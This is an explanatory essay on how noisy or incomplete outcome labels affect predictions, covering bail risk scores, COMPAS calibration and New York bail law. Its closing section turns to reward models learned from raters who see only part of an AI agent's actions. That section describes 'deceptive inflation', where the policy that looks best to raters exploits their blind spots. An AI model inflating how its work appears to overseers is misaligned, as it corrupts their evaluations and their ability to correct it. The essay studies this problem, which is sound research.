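E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[e | X] = E[Y* | X],

where E[Y | X] is the average of Y among people with features X. A model that learns the average label has also learned the average target.

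Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days its patients will stay, but its clerks often record a day or two too many or, just as often, too few. One record is unreliable, but the average of thousands of records for similar patients is about right. If similar patients' stays have a variance of 4 and the clerks' errors add another 4, the hospital needs twice as many records to estimate the average as well as it could without the errors. Once it has them, discounting the predictions would only make them worse.

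Econometricians have long known that random error in an outcome makes estimates less precise without biasing them, while random error in an input usually biases the input's estimated effect toward zero (Hausman, *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, 2001). *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (2026) draws the same contrast. Systematic error, by contrast, raises the average squared error on the target by at least the average squared distortion in the predictions, as Mikhaeil and colleagues prove for linear regression. More data will not remove that distortion.

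All three PSA outcomes have yes-or-no labels, and even random mistakes in such labels seldom average zero, because someone who missed court can only be mislabeled as having appeared. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber et al., 2023) shows that the errors cancel only if false yeses and false noes are equally common at every value of the features. If a clerk flips 5% of records at random, people with a true risk of 10% appear to have a risk of 14%, and people with a true risk of 90% appear to have a risk of 86%. Hausman cites simulations in which misclassifying as few as 2% of outcomes caused significant bias, even in large samples.

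Random flips don't change the ranking of people, though, and a developer who knows the error rate can again correct the output instead of giving it less weight. For example, with s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the measurement equation for arrests turns 14% back into 10%. Hausman describes a method that estimates both error rates from the data, provided that they add up to less than one and the researcher assumes a particular mathematical form for the link between features and outcome.

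Errors also don't cancel out when people record their best guesses. A nurse who can't tell which patients will stay two days and which will stay ten might write down six for all of them. A model trained on those entries would predict the same length of stay for every patient.

*Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) raises the different objection that random noise leads to mistakes about individuals that nobody can find. If a disease affects 10% of patients and a test misses a tenth of those cases, about 1% of all patients have the wrong label, and the developer can't tell which ones. The paper concludes that predictions based on such labels cannot support decisions about individuals. That is a good reason not to treat a yes-or-no prediction as a diagnosis, but it is a weaker objection to a risk estimate, because a doctor who reads "10%" already expects not to know which patients are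 ill.

### Kelley's formula

Psychologists have a well-known formula for discounting a noisy measurement of one person. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, attributes it to Kelley and examines its assumptions. It estimates a person's true score as

(1 − r) × group average + r × observed score,

where r is the test's *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If a student scores 80 on a test with a reliability of 0.6 and the group average is 50, the estimate is 68. With a reliability of zero, everyone would get the group average, and with a reliability of one, everyone would keep their own score.

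A test score includes the student's own luck on the day. Students with unusually high scores were lucky on average, so it makes sense to move their scores down. The same reasoning does not justify shrinking a model's predictions by the reliability of the label. A prediction about a new defendant includes no measurement of that defendant's outcome, which has not happened yet. It is based on many earlier people, whose random errors have mostly canceled out.

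In the hospital example, suppose the average stay is eight days for one kind of patient and five days for all patients. A model trained on enough noisy records will predict eight days for the first kind. If the hospital then shrinks this prediction toward the overall average, using a label reliability of 0.5, it gets 6.5 days, which is a day and a half too low.

Kelley's formula applies to a model's inputs, such as a count of past arrests, which is a noisy measurement of one person's past behavior. The formula is the best straight-line prediction of the true score from the observed one, so a regression that uses a noisy input already gives it less weight. This is the bias toward zero that Hausman describes. A judge who then discounts the model's score because arrest histories are noisy would be correcting for the random part of that noise twice.

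Brennan also points out that a person has one Kelley estimate for each group they belong to. The student with 80 points gets an estimate of 68 in a group that averages 50, but 76 in a group that averages 70. If testers shrink men's scores toward the men's average and women's toward the women's, they will probably change the ranking of the whole population. Anyone who moves a defendant's score toward a base rate also has to choose whether to use the average for all defendants, for those with the same charge or for those from the same city.

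### A rule for combining two estimates

A discount does make sense for systematic error of unknown size. Suppose a model predicts a defendant's risk of committing a crime. Its prediction has *sampling error* because the training data are limited, and the variance of this error, v, shrinks as the data grow. The label also introduces systematic error, whose expected square, b², does not shrink. Another estimate of the same risk, such as the base rate, has an expected squared error of t².

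Give the prediction a weight of w and the rival a weight of 1 − w. If their errors are uncorrelated, the expected squared error of the combination is

w²(v + b²) + (1 − w)²t².

Its derivative with respect to w is 2w(v + b²) − 2(1 − w)t². Setting this to zero gives the best weight:

w = t² / (t² + v + b²).

Suppose t² is 0.04, so the base rate is typically off by about 20 percentage points, and v is 0.01, a typical sampling error of 10 points. With no systematic error, the best weight for the prediction is 0.8. If b² is 0.03, a typical systematic error of about 17 points, the best weight falls to 0.5. With a base rate of 20%, a prediction of 60% becomes 52% at a weight of 0.8 and 40% at a weight of 0.5. A user who overlooked the systematic error and kept the weight at 0.8 would have an expected squared error of 0.027 instead of 0.020. Unlimited training data would reduce v to zero but raise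 the best weight only from 0.5 to 0.57.

The same quantities show how much wider an interval should be. Systematic error raises the prediction's typical error from 10 points to the square root of 0.04, or 20 points, so the interval should be about twice as wide.

The term b² should include only error that remains after any correction. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* makes this distinction for medical studies. Researchers can subtract a bias whose size they know, and they reduce a study's weight to allow for the remaining uncertainty. b² would be zero for a judge who knew the detection rate exactly.

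Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, applied this kind of weighting to eight studies of a treatment for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. Only one was a randomized trial, and the studies differed in their doses, populations and outcomes. An earlier official review had based its main conclusions on the two studies it considered most relevant. Turner and colleagues kept all eight and used expert opinion to estimate the mean and variance of each possible bias. One bias on their checklist is a difference between the outcome a study measured and the outcome that matters, which is the problem of proxies. They subtracted the means from the studies' results and added the variances to their sampling variances. The adjustment moved the combined estimate about 10% further from "no effect" and almost tripled its variance.

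They also warn against weighting studies by a general quality score, because many of its items may have nothing to do with bias and it ignores the direction of the bias. Weighting predictions by observability has the same weaknesses. A low detection rate shows that the label is incomplete, but not whether anyone can correct for what is missing.

### Estimating the error and choosing a rival

The weighting formula is a special case of one in Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*. They consider researchers who have a small randomized trial, which is unbiased but imprecise, and a large set of ordinary medical records, which is precise but may be biased. Their version allows for correlated errors. In the notation used here, if c is the expected product of the two errors, the best weight is

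w = (t² − c) / (t² + v + b² − 2c).

The errors in an arrest score and a base rate are likely to be correlated if the base rate also comes from arrest records, because both miss the same crimes. Suppose each estimate has an expected squared error of 0.04. The best weight is 0.5 with or without correlation, but if the expected product of the two errors is 0.02, the combination's expected squared error is 0.03 instead of 0.02. If police miss the same share of crimes everywhere, moving an arrest score toward the average arrest rate doesn't correct for the missing crimes. A base rate from a victim survey would be a better estimate to combine with the score.

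The formula also requires a value for b², which Oberst and colleagues show is hard to estimate even when an unbiased estimate is available for comparison. The gap between the biased and unbiased estimates includes the sampling error of both. If those errors are independent, estimating the bias is at least as hard as estimating the original quantity. Oberst and colleagues also explain that no way of combining the two estimates can beat the unbiased one alone at every level of bias.

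In one of their simulations, both estimates were equally precise and the researchers estimated the bias from the gap between them. The combination did better than the unbiased estimate alone as long as the bias was less than about two standard errors. Most of the methods they compared did worst when the bias was between three and five standard errors, which is large enough to harm the estimate but small enough to be hard to detect. A judge predicting crime has no unbiased estimate, so a value for b² has to come from an audited sample, victim surveys or informed opinion.

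### Deciding with only a range

Often the best available estimate is a range. Suppose police never arrest the innocent and detect between a quarter and a half of the crimes committed by people like a certain defendant. An arrest score of 0.20 then means a crime risk between 0.4 and 0.8. Economists call this *partial identification*, because the data can only narrow the answer to a range, however large the sample. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that researchers should report such ranges and criticizes the "incredible certitude" of exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions.

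A range of possible risks is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose a crime does 1 unit of harm, and supervision always prevents the crime but does some harm itself. If supervision does 0.3 units of harm, the court should supervise this defendant, whose crime risk is above 0.3 at every possible detection rate. If it does 0.9 units, the court should not, because the risk is always below 0.9. If it does between 0.4 and 0.8 units, the answer depends on how the court deals with uncertainty.

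A court could minimize the worst possible loss. Supervision causes a fixed loss k, while doing nothing could cause a loss as high as 0.8, so the court supervises whenever k is below 0.8. It could instead minimize the worst possible *regret*, which is the gap between the loss from its choice and the loss from the best choice for the true risk. The regret is at most k − 0.4 if the court orders supervision and at most 0.8 − k if it doesn't. These are equal when k is 0.6, so the court supervises when k is below 0.6. A court could also average over the possible detection rates. If every rate from 0.25 to 0.5 is equally likely, the average crime risk is about 0.55.

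| Cost of supervision | Smallest worst-case loss | Smallest worst-case regret | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Supervise | Supervise | Supervise |
| 0.58 | Supervise | Supervise | Do not supervise |
| 0.70 | Supervise | Do not supervise | Do not supervise |

The averaging rule's answer depends on an arbitrary choice. If the court treats every *crime risk* from 0.4 to 0.8 as equally likely, instead of every detection rate, the average is 0.6 and the middle row changes to "supervise". A court that believes the state must prove its case might reject all three rules and supervise only if the lowest possible risk, 0.4, is above the threshold. Statistics can't settle which rule is right, because the choice depends on who should bear the uncertainty.

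If the goal is to respond to crime, undetected crime is also a reason to lower the score required before acting, rather than raise it as proposed. The supplement to *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* considers a user who would act on a crime risk of 50%. If police miss a share γ of crimes, that user should act on an arrest risk of (1 − γ)/2, which is 25% when police miss half of all crimes. A court may still have legal or moral reasons to require a higher score, but it would knowingly allow more crime as a result.

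The right threshold can also move when the error could go in either direction. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022), by Rothblum and Yona, derives the threshold that minimizes worst-case regret when a score's stated risks may be off by a limited amount. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) describes their framework as covering yes-or-no outcomes with two possible actions and limiting the gap between the true and stated rates at each score. An arrest score that always understates crime would need to be corrected before this method is applied.

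Discarding the score is seldom the best response to a range. With no information about the defendant's risk, the range runs from 0 to 1. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) derives the smallest worst-case regret for the equivalent medical problem, which in the court's terms is the smaller of k and 1 − k. If supervision costs 0.5, the worst-case regret without the score is 0.5. With the score and the range of detection rates, the court can supervise and keep the worst-case regret to 0.1, even though the score's meaning is uncertain by a factor of two.

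Under the weighting formula, when errors are uncorrelated, the weight reaches zero only if the rival is perfect. When errors are correlated, it also reaches zero if c equals t², because the prediction then has all of the rival's error plus more of its own. Some courts may also have practical reasons to drop a score, for example if judges would ignore any instruction to discount it.

### How much hidden crime would overturn a finding

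Even without a believable range for the label error, a researcher can calculate how large the error would have to be to change a conclusion. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova do this for COMPAS with data from Broward County, Florida. Defenders of COMPAS had argued that it is *calibrated* by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score have the same rearrest rate. In these data, the differences in rearrest rate between Black and white defendants with the same score were no larger than chance would produce (p = 0.49).

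The researchers asked whether COMPAS would also be calibrated for reoffending. They assumed that police never arrest the innocent and that the data include every Black defendant who reoffended but miss some of the white ones. These assumptions are unrealistic, but they keep the mathematics simple. The missing share can also represent hidden reoffending among white defendants beyond any among Black defendants. If 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, COMPAS could fail the calibration test, depending on those defendants' scores, and at 7% it would fail regardless of their scores.

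A different statistical test was even more fragile. Twenty hidden reoffenders were enough to make COMPAS fail it if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10. When the researchers ruled out such concentrated patterns by limiting the hidden share at each score to about 10%, it still took only 30.

The tool's accuracy is also uncertain. COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.69 for rearrest in both groups. If 5% of white defendants reoffended without being rearrested, its AUC for reoffending in that group could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% did, which would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal, the range would be 0.51 to 0.84.

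Label error can also make a fair tool look biased. The researchers built another risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it overestimated the rearrest risk of white offenders compared with Black offenders. If the records missed 1,001 white reoffenders, or 6.9% of the total, that could account for the whole discrepancy.

These thresholds are worst cases, because they assume the hidden reoffenders have the scores that do the most damage. The researchers' simulations suggest that these people would usually be spread across the scores. The assumed direction may also be wrong for violent offenses, since White offenders had the higher arrest rates in police records from 16 states. But the margins are still small compared with known differences in detection. The finding that COMPAS is calibrated therefore deserves full weight as evidence about arrests, but very little when it is used to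 draw conclusions about crime.

The rearrest data can't show how much reoffending is hidden. The researchers tried two standard estimation methods with different assumptions. They estimated that police had missed 12% to 18% of white reoffenders using one method, depending on the model, and 54% or 55% using the other. Both methods generally gave higher figures for white than for Black reoffenders, which the researchers attribute to poor models and to assumptions that are unlikely to hold.

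Sometimes label error makes a tool look worse than it is. If police miss crimes at random, with the same probability for every offender, then

measured AUC = (1 − ρ) × true AUC + ρ/2,

where ρ is the share of people without a rearrest who in fact reoffended. If ρ is 20%, a measured AUC of 0.69 means a true AUC of about 0.74. A judge who discounts an arrest score for its low AUC and then again for undetected crime may therefore be counting part of the same problem twice.

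### Incomplete records and uncertain records

The best weight depends on how uncertain the systematic error is, which can differ a lot from how much the label misses. The table applies the weighting formula to an arrest score of 0.20, with t² = 0.04 and v = 0.01 as before. It assumes that there are no wrongful arrests and that every crime risk in the range is equally likely. The user corrects the score to the middle of the range, so b² is the remaining variance.

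| What the user knows about detection | Crime risk | b² | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police detect exactly 25% of crimes | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Police detect between 50% and 100% | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.003 | 0.75 |
| Police detect between 25% and 50% | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.013 | 0.63 |

No target in the table is harder to observe than the one in the top row, since police miss three-quarters of all crimes, yet its prediction gets the most weight because the user knows exactly how much is missing. But dividing an arrest risk by 0.25 to correct for missed crimes multiplies its sampling variance by 16, so the developer would need far more data to keep v at 0.01.

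Observability is therefore only a guide to the right weight, and a user with direct evidence about the label's errors should rely on that evidence instead.

The formula also applies only to different estimates of the same quantity. If a crime prediction gets a weight of 0.5, the remaining 0.5 goes to another estimate of crime, such as a base rate from a victim survey, and not to the failure-to-appear score, which predicts something else.

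## When the least observable outcome matters most

Under premise 4 of the argument for weighting by observability, a decision-maker should rely less on a prediction as its unknown error grows. A judge might find this backwards, because it means trusting the score for missed hearings more than the score for violent crime, even though a missed hearing usually wastes some of the court's time and a violent crime can kill someone.

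### Reliability and value

The word "weight" covers two different numbers here. A *reliability weight* is how closely an estimate should follow a score instead of a rival such as the base rate, and the earlier weighting formula calculates it. A *value weight* is how bad the outcome would be. For each outcome, the expected harm of releasing someone is

value weight × best estimate of the risk,

and the judge adds these up. Reliability affects only the estimate.

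Suppose, for illustration, that a missed hearing does 1 unit of harm, a violent crime does 40 and detention does 2.5. A defendant has a 20% risk of missing court and a violence score of 10%, and the base rate for violence is 4%. The judge gives the violence score a reliability weight of 0.5, so the best estimate of the risk of violence is 7%, halfway between the score and the base rate. The expected harm of release is 0.20 × 1 + 0.07 × 40 = 3.0 units. If detention would prevent both outcomes, the judge should detain, because 3.0 is more than the 2.5 units of harm detention does.

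Suppose the county's table of release conditions gives violence half weight because the score is unreliable. The expected harm becomes 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 40 = 2.2 units, and the judge releases the defendant.

| Treatment of the violence score | Violence risk used | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it fully | 10% | 4.2 | Detain |
| Move it halfway to the base rate | 7% | 3.0 | Detain |
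| Halve the violence term | 5% | 2.2 | Release |
| Replace it with the base rate | 4% | 1.8 | Release |
| Leave violence out | 0% | 0.2 | Release |

Halving the term amounts to assuming that a violent crime does 20 units of harm instead of 40, which nobody in the example believes. It understates the harm by 0.8 units for every defendant, because it moves each score halfway to zero instead of halfway to 4%. The error grows as the outcome gets more serious and the score less reliable, so it is largest for the outcomes that worry judges most.

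Premise 4 survives this objection if it applies only to estimates. Reliability can still change the decision, because a judge with no confidence in the score would use the base rate and release this defendant. But uncertainty alone does not reduce expected harm. A risk that is equally likely to be 2% or 12% carries the same expected harm as a risk of exactly 7%. A court may still refuse to jail people on such uncertain evidence, but it should say so instead of building the refusal into a small coefficient.

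An outcome's importance does affect whether it is worth measuring better. In the example, an error of 5 percentage points changes the expected harm by 0.05 units for missed hearings and by 2 units for violence.

### Using missed dates to predict violence

A court might hope to avoid predicting violent crime, which is poorly observed, by predicting missed court dates instead. If people who miss court also tend to commit violent crimes, jailing those most likely to miss court would reduce violence too. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this in their New York simulation, which jails as many people as the judges did but chooses them by predicted risk. They trained separate models on different outcomes and compared each model's results with the judges' decisions.

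| Outcome used to rank defendants | Fewer missed dates | Fewer rearrests | Fewer violent rearrests | Fewer rearrests for murder, rape or robbery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 24.7% | 11.1% | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Any rearrest | 15.0% | 17.7% | 30.9% | 40.9% |
| Violent rearrest | 2.5% | 9.1% | 43.2% | 57.2% |
| Rearrest for murder, rape or robbery | 3.4% | 8.4% | 42.8% | 57.3% |

Ranking defendants by their predicted risk of missing court reduces violent rearrests, but achieves less than half of the possible reduction. Police rearrested 4.8% of the released defendants in the top 1% of that ranking for murder, rape or robbery, compared with 1.9% of all released defendants. They rearrested 13.6% of those in the top 1% when the ranking came from the model trained on those three crimes.

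The table also shows what a court would give up by preferring the better-observed outcome. For every 1,000 defendants, switching from the first ranking to the last would mean about 24 more missed dates and 5 more rearrests overall, but 6 fewer rearrests for murder, rape or robbery. That is about four more missed dates and two more rearrests for lesser offenses for each serious rearrest avoided. Most people would probably accept that tradeoff. They might accept it even if half of the apparent reduction in violence came from label error, which would double both figures.

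Only the first column measures something courts observe directly. The other three count arrests, so a 57.3% fall in arrests for serious violence need not mean an equal fall in serious violence. Police solve murders far more often than rapes, so a model trained on arrests for both will learn more from the murders. The 57.3% also relies on imputed outcomes, and the test of how much imputation mattered covered only missed dates. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure but weaker reasons to rank people by missed dates instead, because error would have to account for the entire 44-point advantage before the two rankings were equally good at preventing violence.

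Kleinberg and colleagues ran these comparisons to check for *omitted payoff bias*, which arises when a researcher evaluates decisions by one outcome although the decision-maker also cares about others. For example, a model could beat judges on missed court dates by releasing violent people who always appear. A researcher who measured only missed court dates would conclude that the model had improved on the judges' decisions. Omitted payoff bias differs from label error because it can occur even if every record is perfect.

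In New York, each of the models did better than the judges on every outcome in the table, so the judges' decisions were worse however a court weighs those four outcomes. This comparison may be unfair to the judges on violence, since the law required them to consider only flight. It also leaves out other goals, such as racial equity. Under the missed-date ranking, 90.1% of the people in jail would have been Black or Hispanic, compared with 88.9% under the judges. When the researchers required the jail population to match the racial makeup of all defendants, the reduction in missed dates fell only from 24.7% to 23.0%.

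Other decisions have goals that nobody measures. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of sentencing, where a judge may consider deterrence, retribution and remorse as well as the risk of reoffending. A model that predicted reoffending better than the judge would therefore not show that the judge's sentences were wrong.

The PSA's separate scores help here, because a judge can see the risk of missed court dates and the risk of violence side by side. But somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each outcome, and they can't work that out from data on how well courts observe each one.

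### The judge's own intuition

A judge who relies less on a violence score has to rely more on something else, often intuition. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when professional intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had long studied errors of judgment and Klein had studied skilled experts such as fire commanders, but they agreed on two conditions. The situation must contain cues that reliably indicate what will happen, and the expert must have been able to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

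Judges get fairly good feedback on missed hearings, because the court knows about them the same day, but poor feedback on violence. A judge in New York who released 1,000 people could expect police to rearrest about 19 of them for murder, rape or robbery, perhaps months later, and the new cases might go to a different judge. The judge would not hear about crimes that police never solved. The judge would also never learn how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so a mistaken belief that a certain kind of defendant is dangerous could last a whole career.

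In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, a bail judge who jails everyone who looks menacing cannot find out when that impression was wrong, although bail judges do not cause the crimes they fear.

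Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists court judges, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among the professionals who perform poorly despite experience, and livestock judges and test pilots among those who perform well. The same person can be an expert at one task and a novice at another, so a judge who is excellent at weighing testimony may still be bad at forecasting violence.

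Statistical models usually do at least as well as people when cues are weak, mainly because they apply the cues consistently. In a review of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein describe, models were more accurate in 63, people were more accurate in 8, and the rest showed no difference. New York's judges seem to have been inconsistent. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their decisions were fairly uniform for defendants with a low predicted risk of missing court but varied widely for those with a high predicted risk.

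Kahneman and Klein's conditions for building a model include "a reliable and measurable criterion". Arrest is measurable, but it is an unreliable criterion for crime. This also complicates comparisons between models and people. Guerdan and colleagues point out that people usually reason about the target (here, crime) while models predict the label (arrest), so a test against the label can favor the model unfairly. Suppose a woman tells the court that the defendant has beaten her many times and that she never called the police. A judge who believes her and predicts more violence may well be right, even if no arrest follows and the prediction counts as a mistake in the test.

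Under the weighting formula, the weight a score should get depends on the quality of the alternative. If a violence score is typically off by 20 percentage points and a judge's intuition by 30, and their errors are unrelated, the score should get a weight of 0.69. If both have learned from the same arrests, their errors will be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the score's best weight rises to 0.86, and adding the judge's intuition reduces the expected squared error by less than 4%. The judge's intuition reduces the error more when it draws on independent information, such as the woman's account.

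Premise 4 therefore needs to compare the score with the available alternatives, because the score's unknown error is a reason to rely on it less only to the extent that something better is available.

### When people respond to the weights

So far, the weights have affected only what a judge believes, but they work differently when someone is rewarded for doing well on the outcomes. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a larger bonus may lead the teacher to neglect those. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance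 rating.

In their model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task and finds extra effort increasingly costly. Suppose the employer can measure the first task but not the second, and the worker would do some of each without a bonus. The best reward for each unit of measured output is

(B₁ − mB₂) / (1 + rσ²h).

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from one more unit of effort on each task, and m is how much effort on the second task the worker gives up for each extra unit on the first. In the denominator, r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the random error in measuring the first task, and h is how quickly extra effort on that task gets harder for the worker. The reward should be weaker when the measure is noisier, because noise makes the worker's pay riskier.

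If the measurement is perfect, the denominator is 1 and the best reward is B₁ − mB₂. If both benefits are 1 and the tasks do not compete (m = 0), the best reward is 1, the full value of the measured work. If each extra hour on the measured task takes half an hour from the other (m = 0.5), the best reward is 0.5. If the unmeasured task is also three times as valuable as the measured one, the best reward is −0.5, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is useful and perfectly observed.

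Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who can easily check whether a contractor finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the contractor can shift effort freely between speed and care, and the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time. They suggest this helps explain why such bonuses are rare in home remodeling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

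This result is a reason not to weight outcomes by observability when the weights become rewards. A county might pay its pretrial staff a bonus for each client who appears in court, because appearances are easy to count. Staff hours are fixed, so more time on reminder calls leaves less for helping clients avoid violent disputes. Attendance would improve, but violence might increase. The same conflict can arise when developers train an AI system on a reward model.

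The conflict disappears if work on one task also advances the other. A home visit might both remind a client of a hearing and calm a dispute. In that case m is negative, and the bonus should be larger than the value of attendance alone. The county could also divide the work, paying one employee bonuses for attendance and another a fixed salary for violence prevention. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and offer stronger rewards to the first.

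This argument gives a judge no reason to trust a failure-to-appear score less, because a prediction about a particular defendant does not become less accurate when the judge pays attention to it. Premise 4 can therefore be kept as a rule for forming estimates, but it is a poor rule for setting bonuses.

### New York's bail standard

New York, for example, has given danger no formal weight in individual bail decisions. The law in force during the study by Kleinberg and colleagues required judges to consider only flight risk. The state changed its bail law in 2019 and has amended it several times since, but Section 510.10 of the Criminal Procedure Law, in the New York State Senate's *Securing order; when required; alternatives available; standard to be applied*, still requires a court to determine whether the defendant "poses a risk of flight to avoid prosecution". The court must then choose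 conditions that will reasonably assure the defendant's return.

According to Vital City's *'A Confusing Mess'*, an account of how judges see the bail laws, the most notable change in 2023 removed a requirement to choose the least restrictive alternative. The governor presented this as giving judges more authority to detain dangerous defendants, but the purpose of bail was still to get people back to court.

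The law does require judges to consider facts that suggest danger, including a defendant's history with firearms, any violation of a protection order and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. But judges must connect these facts to flight. In the 2025 case *Kon*, the state's highest court held that a trial judge had wrongly jailed a defendant without making the required findings. New York Courts' *Reasons for a Securing Order*, guidance written after the ruling, tells judges to explain why a defendant does or does not pose a flight risk. They may consider circumstances outside the statute's list only if these are relevant to flight.

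Bail law also accounts for danger through the charge. For most offenses outside a statutory list, a judge cannot set bail and must release the defendant, with conditions if necessary. The list includes most violent felonies and any crime that allegedly caused a death. It also covers some people charged with harming a person or property while on release for a similar charge. In those cases, the prosecutor must show reasonable cause to believe that the defendant committed both crimes. This requirement gives some protection against wrongful arrests, but it does not address crimes that police never detect.

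The flight standard was an issue in the 2026 race for governor. Fanelli (2026) reported in *Blakeman touts 'dangerousness standard' in setting bail, claiming crime is up* that the Republican candidate, Bruce Blakeman, called for a "dangerousness standard" and cited a statewide crime wave, but that crime data gave a more complicated picture. Statewide crime totals are weak evidence about a bail law because they do not separate crimes by released defendants from crimes by everyone else.

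One case that opponents of the bail law cite shows how hard it can be to tell flight risk from dangerousness. In June 2025 a man in Rochester shot at a police officer while fleeing a deadly robbery, and a court later found him guilty of murder. He had been out on bail for drug charges and had already skipped his sentencing, according to *Bail reform remains major issue in NY governor's race* (Fanelli, 2026). The courts therefore had a recorded absence and an open warrant, so once police had found him, a judge could have treated him as a flight risk without a dangerousness standard.

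A dangerousness standard would let judges count the harm of violence directly, which the flight standard does not. But judges would still have to estimate who is dangerous from the same arrest records, facts of the charge and personal impressions.

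## Reward models trained by people who see part of the outcome

A person who rates an AI agent's work, like a judge reading an arrest record, may see only part of what happened. If the agent's log shows one successful step and then nothing, the rater has to guess whether the agent stopped there or something went wrong that the log leaves out. Researchers have worked out what a reward model learns from such guesses and what an AI system then learns from the reward model.

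### Learning from comparisons

Call everything an AI system does in one attempt at a task, together with the effects, a *history*, h. Each step earns a positive or negative reward, and the *return* G(h) is the sum of these rewards. It measures how good the outcome was by the rater's own standards, so it is the target. The rater never writes it down. They look at two histories and pick the better one, and that choice is the label. The usual model of the choice is

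Pr(rater prefers h₁ to h₂) = σ(β × (G(h₁) − G(h₂))),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β measures how consistently the rater picks the better history. With β = 1, a rater prefers h₁ 50% of the time if the returns are equal, 73% of the time if h₁ is better by 1, and 95% of the time if it is better by 3.

Raters make mistakes under this model, but the mistakes are random and do little harm because they cancel out, much like those of the hospital clerks who record a day too many as often as a day too few. If 73% of a large number of choices favor h₁, the developer can invert the formula to conclude that its return is higher by 1. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that unlimited comparisons reveal every return except for a constant added to all of them, and that constant doesn't affect which behavior is best.

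Some labels are also missing, because people compare only outputs that the AI system produced and the developer showed them. Developers can fill these gaps more easily than courts can, by generating more outputs and paying for more comparisons. But that doesn't help if raters misjudge what they see.

### What a rater infers from a log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, change one assumption of the usual model. The rater sees only an observation, such as a log, and forms a belief about which histories could have produced it. The rater then compares *expected* returns under that belief. In symbols, a history h that produces the observation o(h) appears to have the return

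G_obs(h) = Σ B(h′ | o(h)) × G(h′),

where the sum runs over all possible histories h′, and B(h′ | o(h)) is the probability the rater gives to h′ after seeing o(h).

The developer's algorithm assumes that the rater saw everything. If each history always produces the same observation, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns G_obs instead of G. Further training then favors the behavior with the highest average G_obs, which is the one that looks best. Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

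The difference between G_obs and G is the label error. It is systematic because raters with the same belief misjudge a given history in the same way. It averages zero in the special case where the rater knows exactly how the AI system behaves and reasons perfectly about probabilities. For example, a rater who knew that an agent hid every failure would lower their ratings of logs that show no failures by the right amount. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic, and it is especially hard to achieve while training keeps changing the agent's behavior.

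*RLHS* (2025) studies people who misjudge how an interaction with an AI system will affect them later. This can happen even when they see everything the system did. For example, a customer might read every word of a chatbot's advice and still not foresee that following it will cost them money.

### Why the best-looking behavior misleads

A *policy* is the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. Let J be a policy's average true return and J_obs its average apparent return. Lang and colleagues split the label error for each history into an overestimation error, E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and an underestimation error, E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). They then define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

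- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs.
- *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J.

Deceptive inflation does not require intent to deceive. Overjustification gives the rater a more accurate picture, but it takes effort away from the task itself. The researchers compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

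The main theorem in "When Your AIs Deceive You" assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation. Under that assumption, a policy that looks best but is not must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is truly best but does not look best.

The proof is short. For any history, at least one of the two errors is zero, so E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. Averaging over everything a policy does gives

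average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J.

The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so its J_obs − J is larger. This difference equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, so the best-looking policy must have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. A higher overestimation error together with a higher J_obs counts as deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error together with a lower J counts as overjustification.

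Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result quantitatively in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. If the policy that looks best to raters is 3 units worse than the truly best one, the raters' errors must favor it over the truly best one by at least 3 units.

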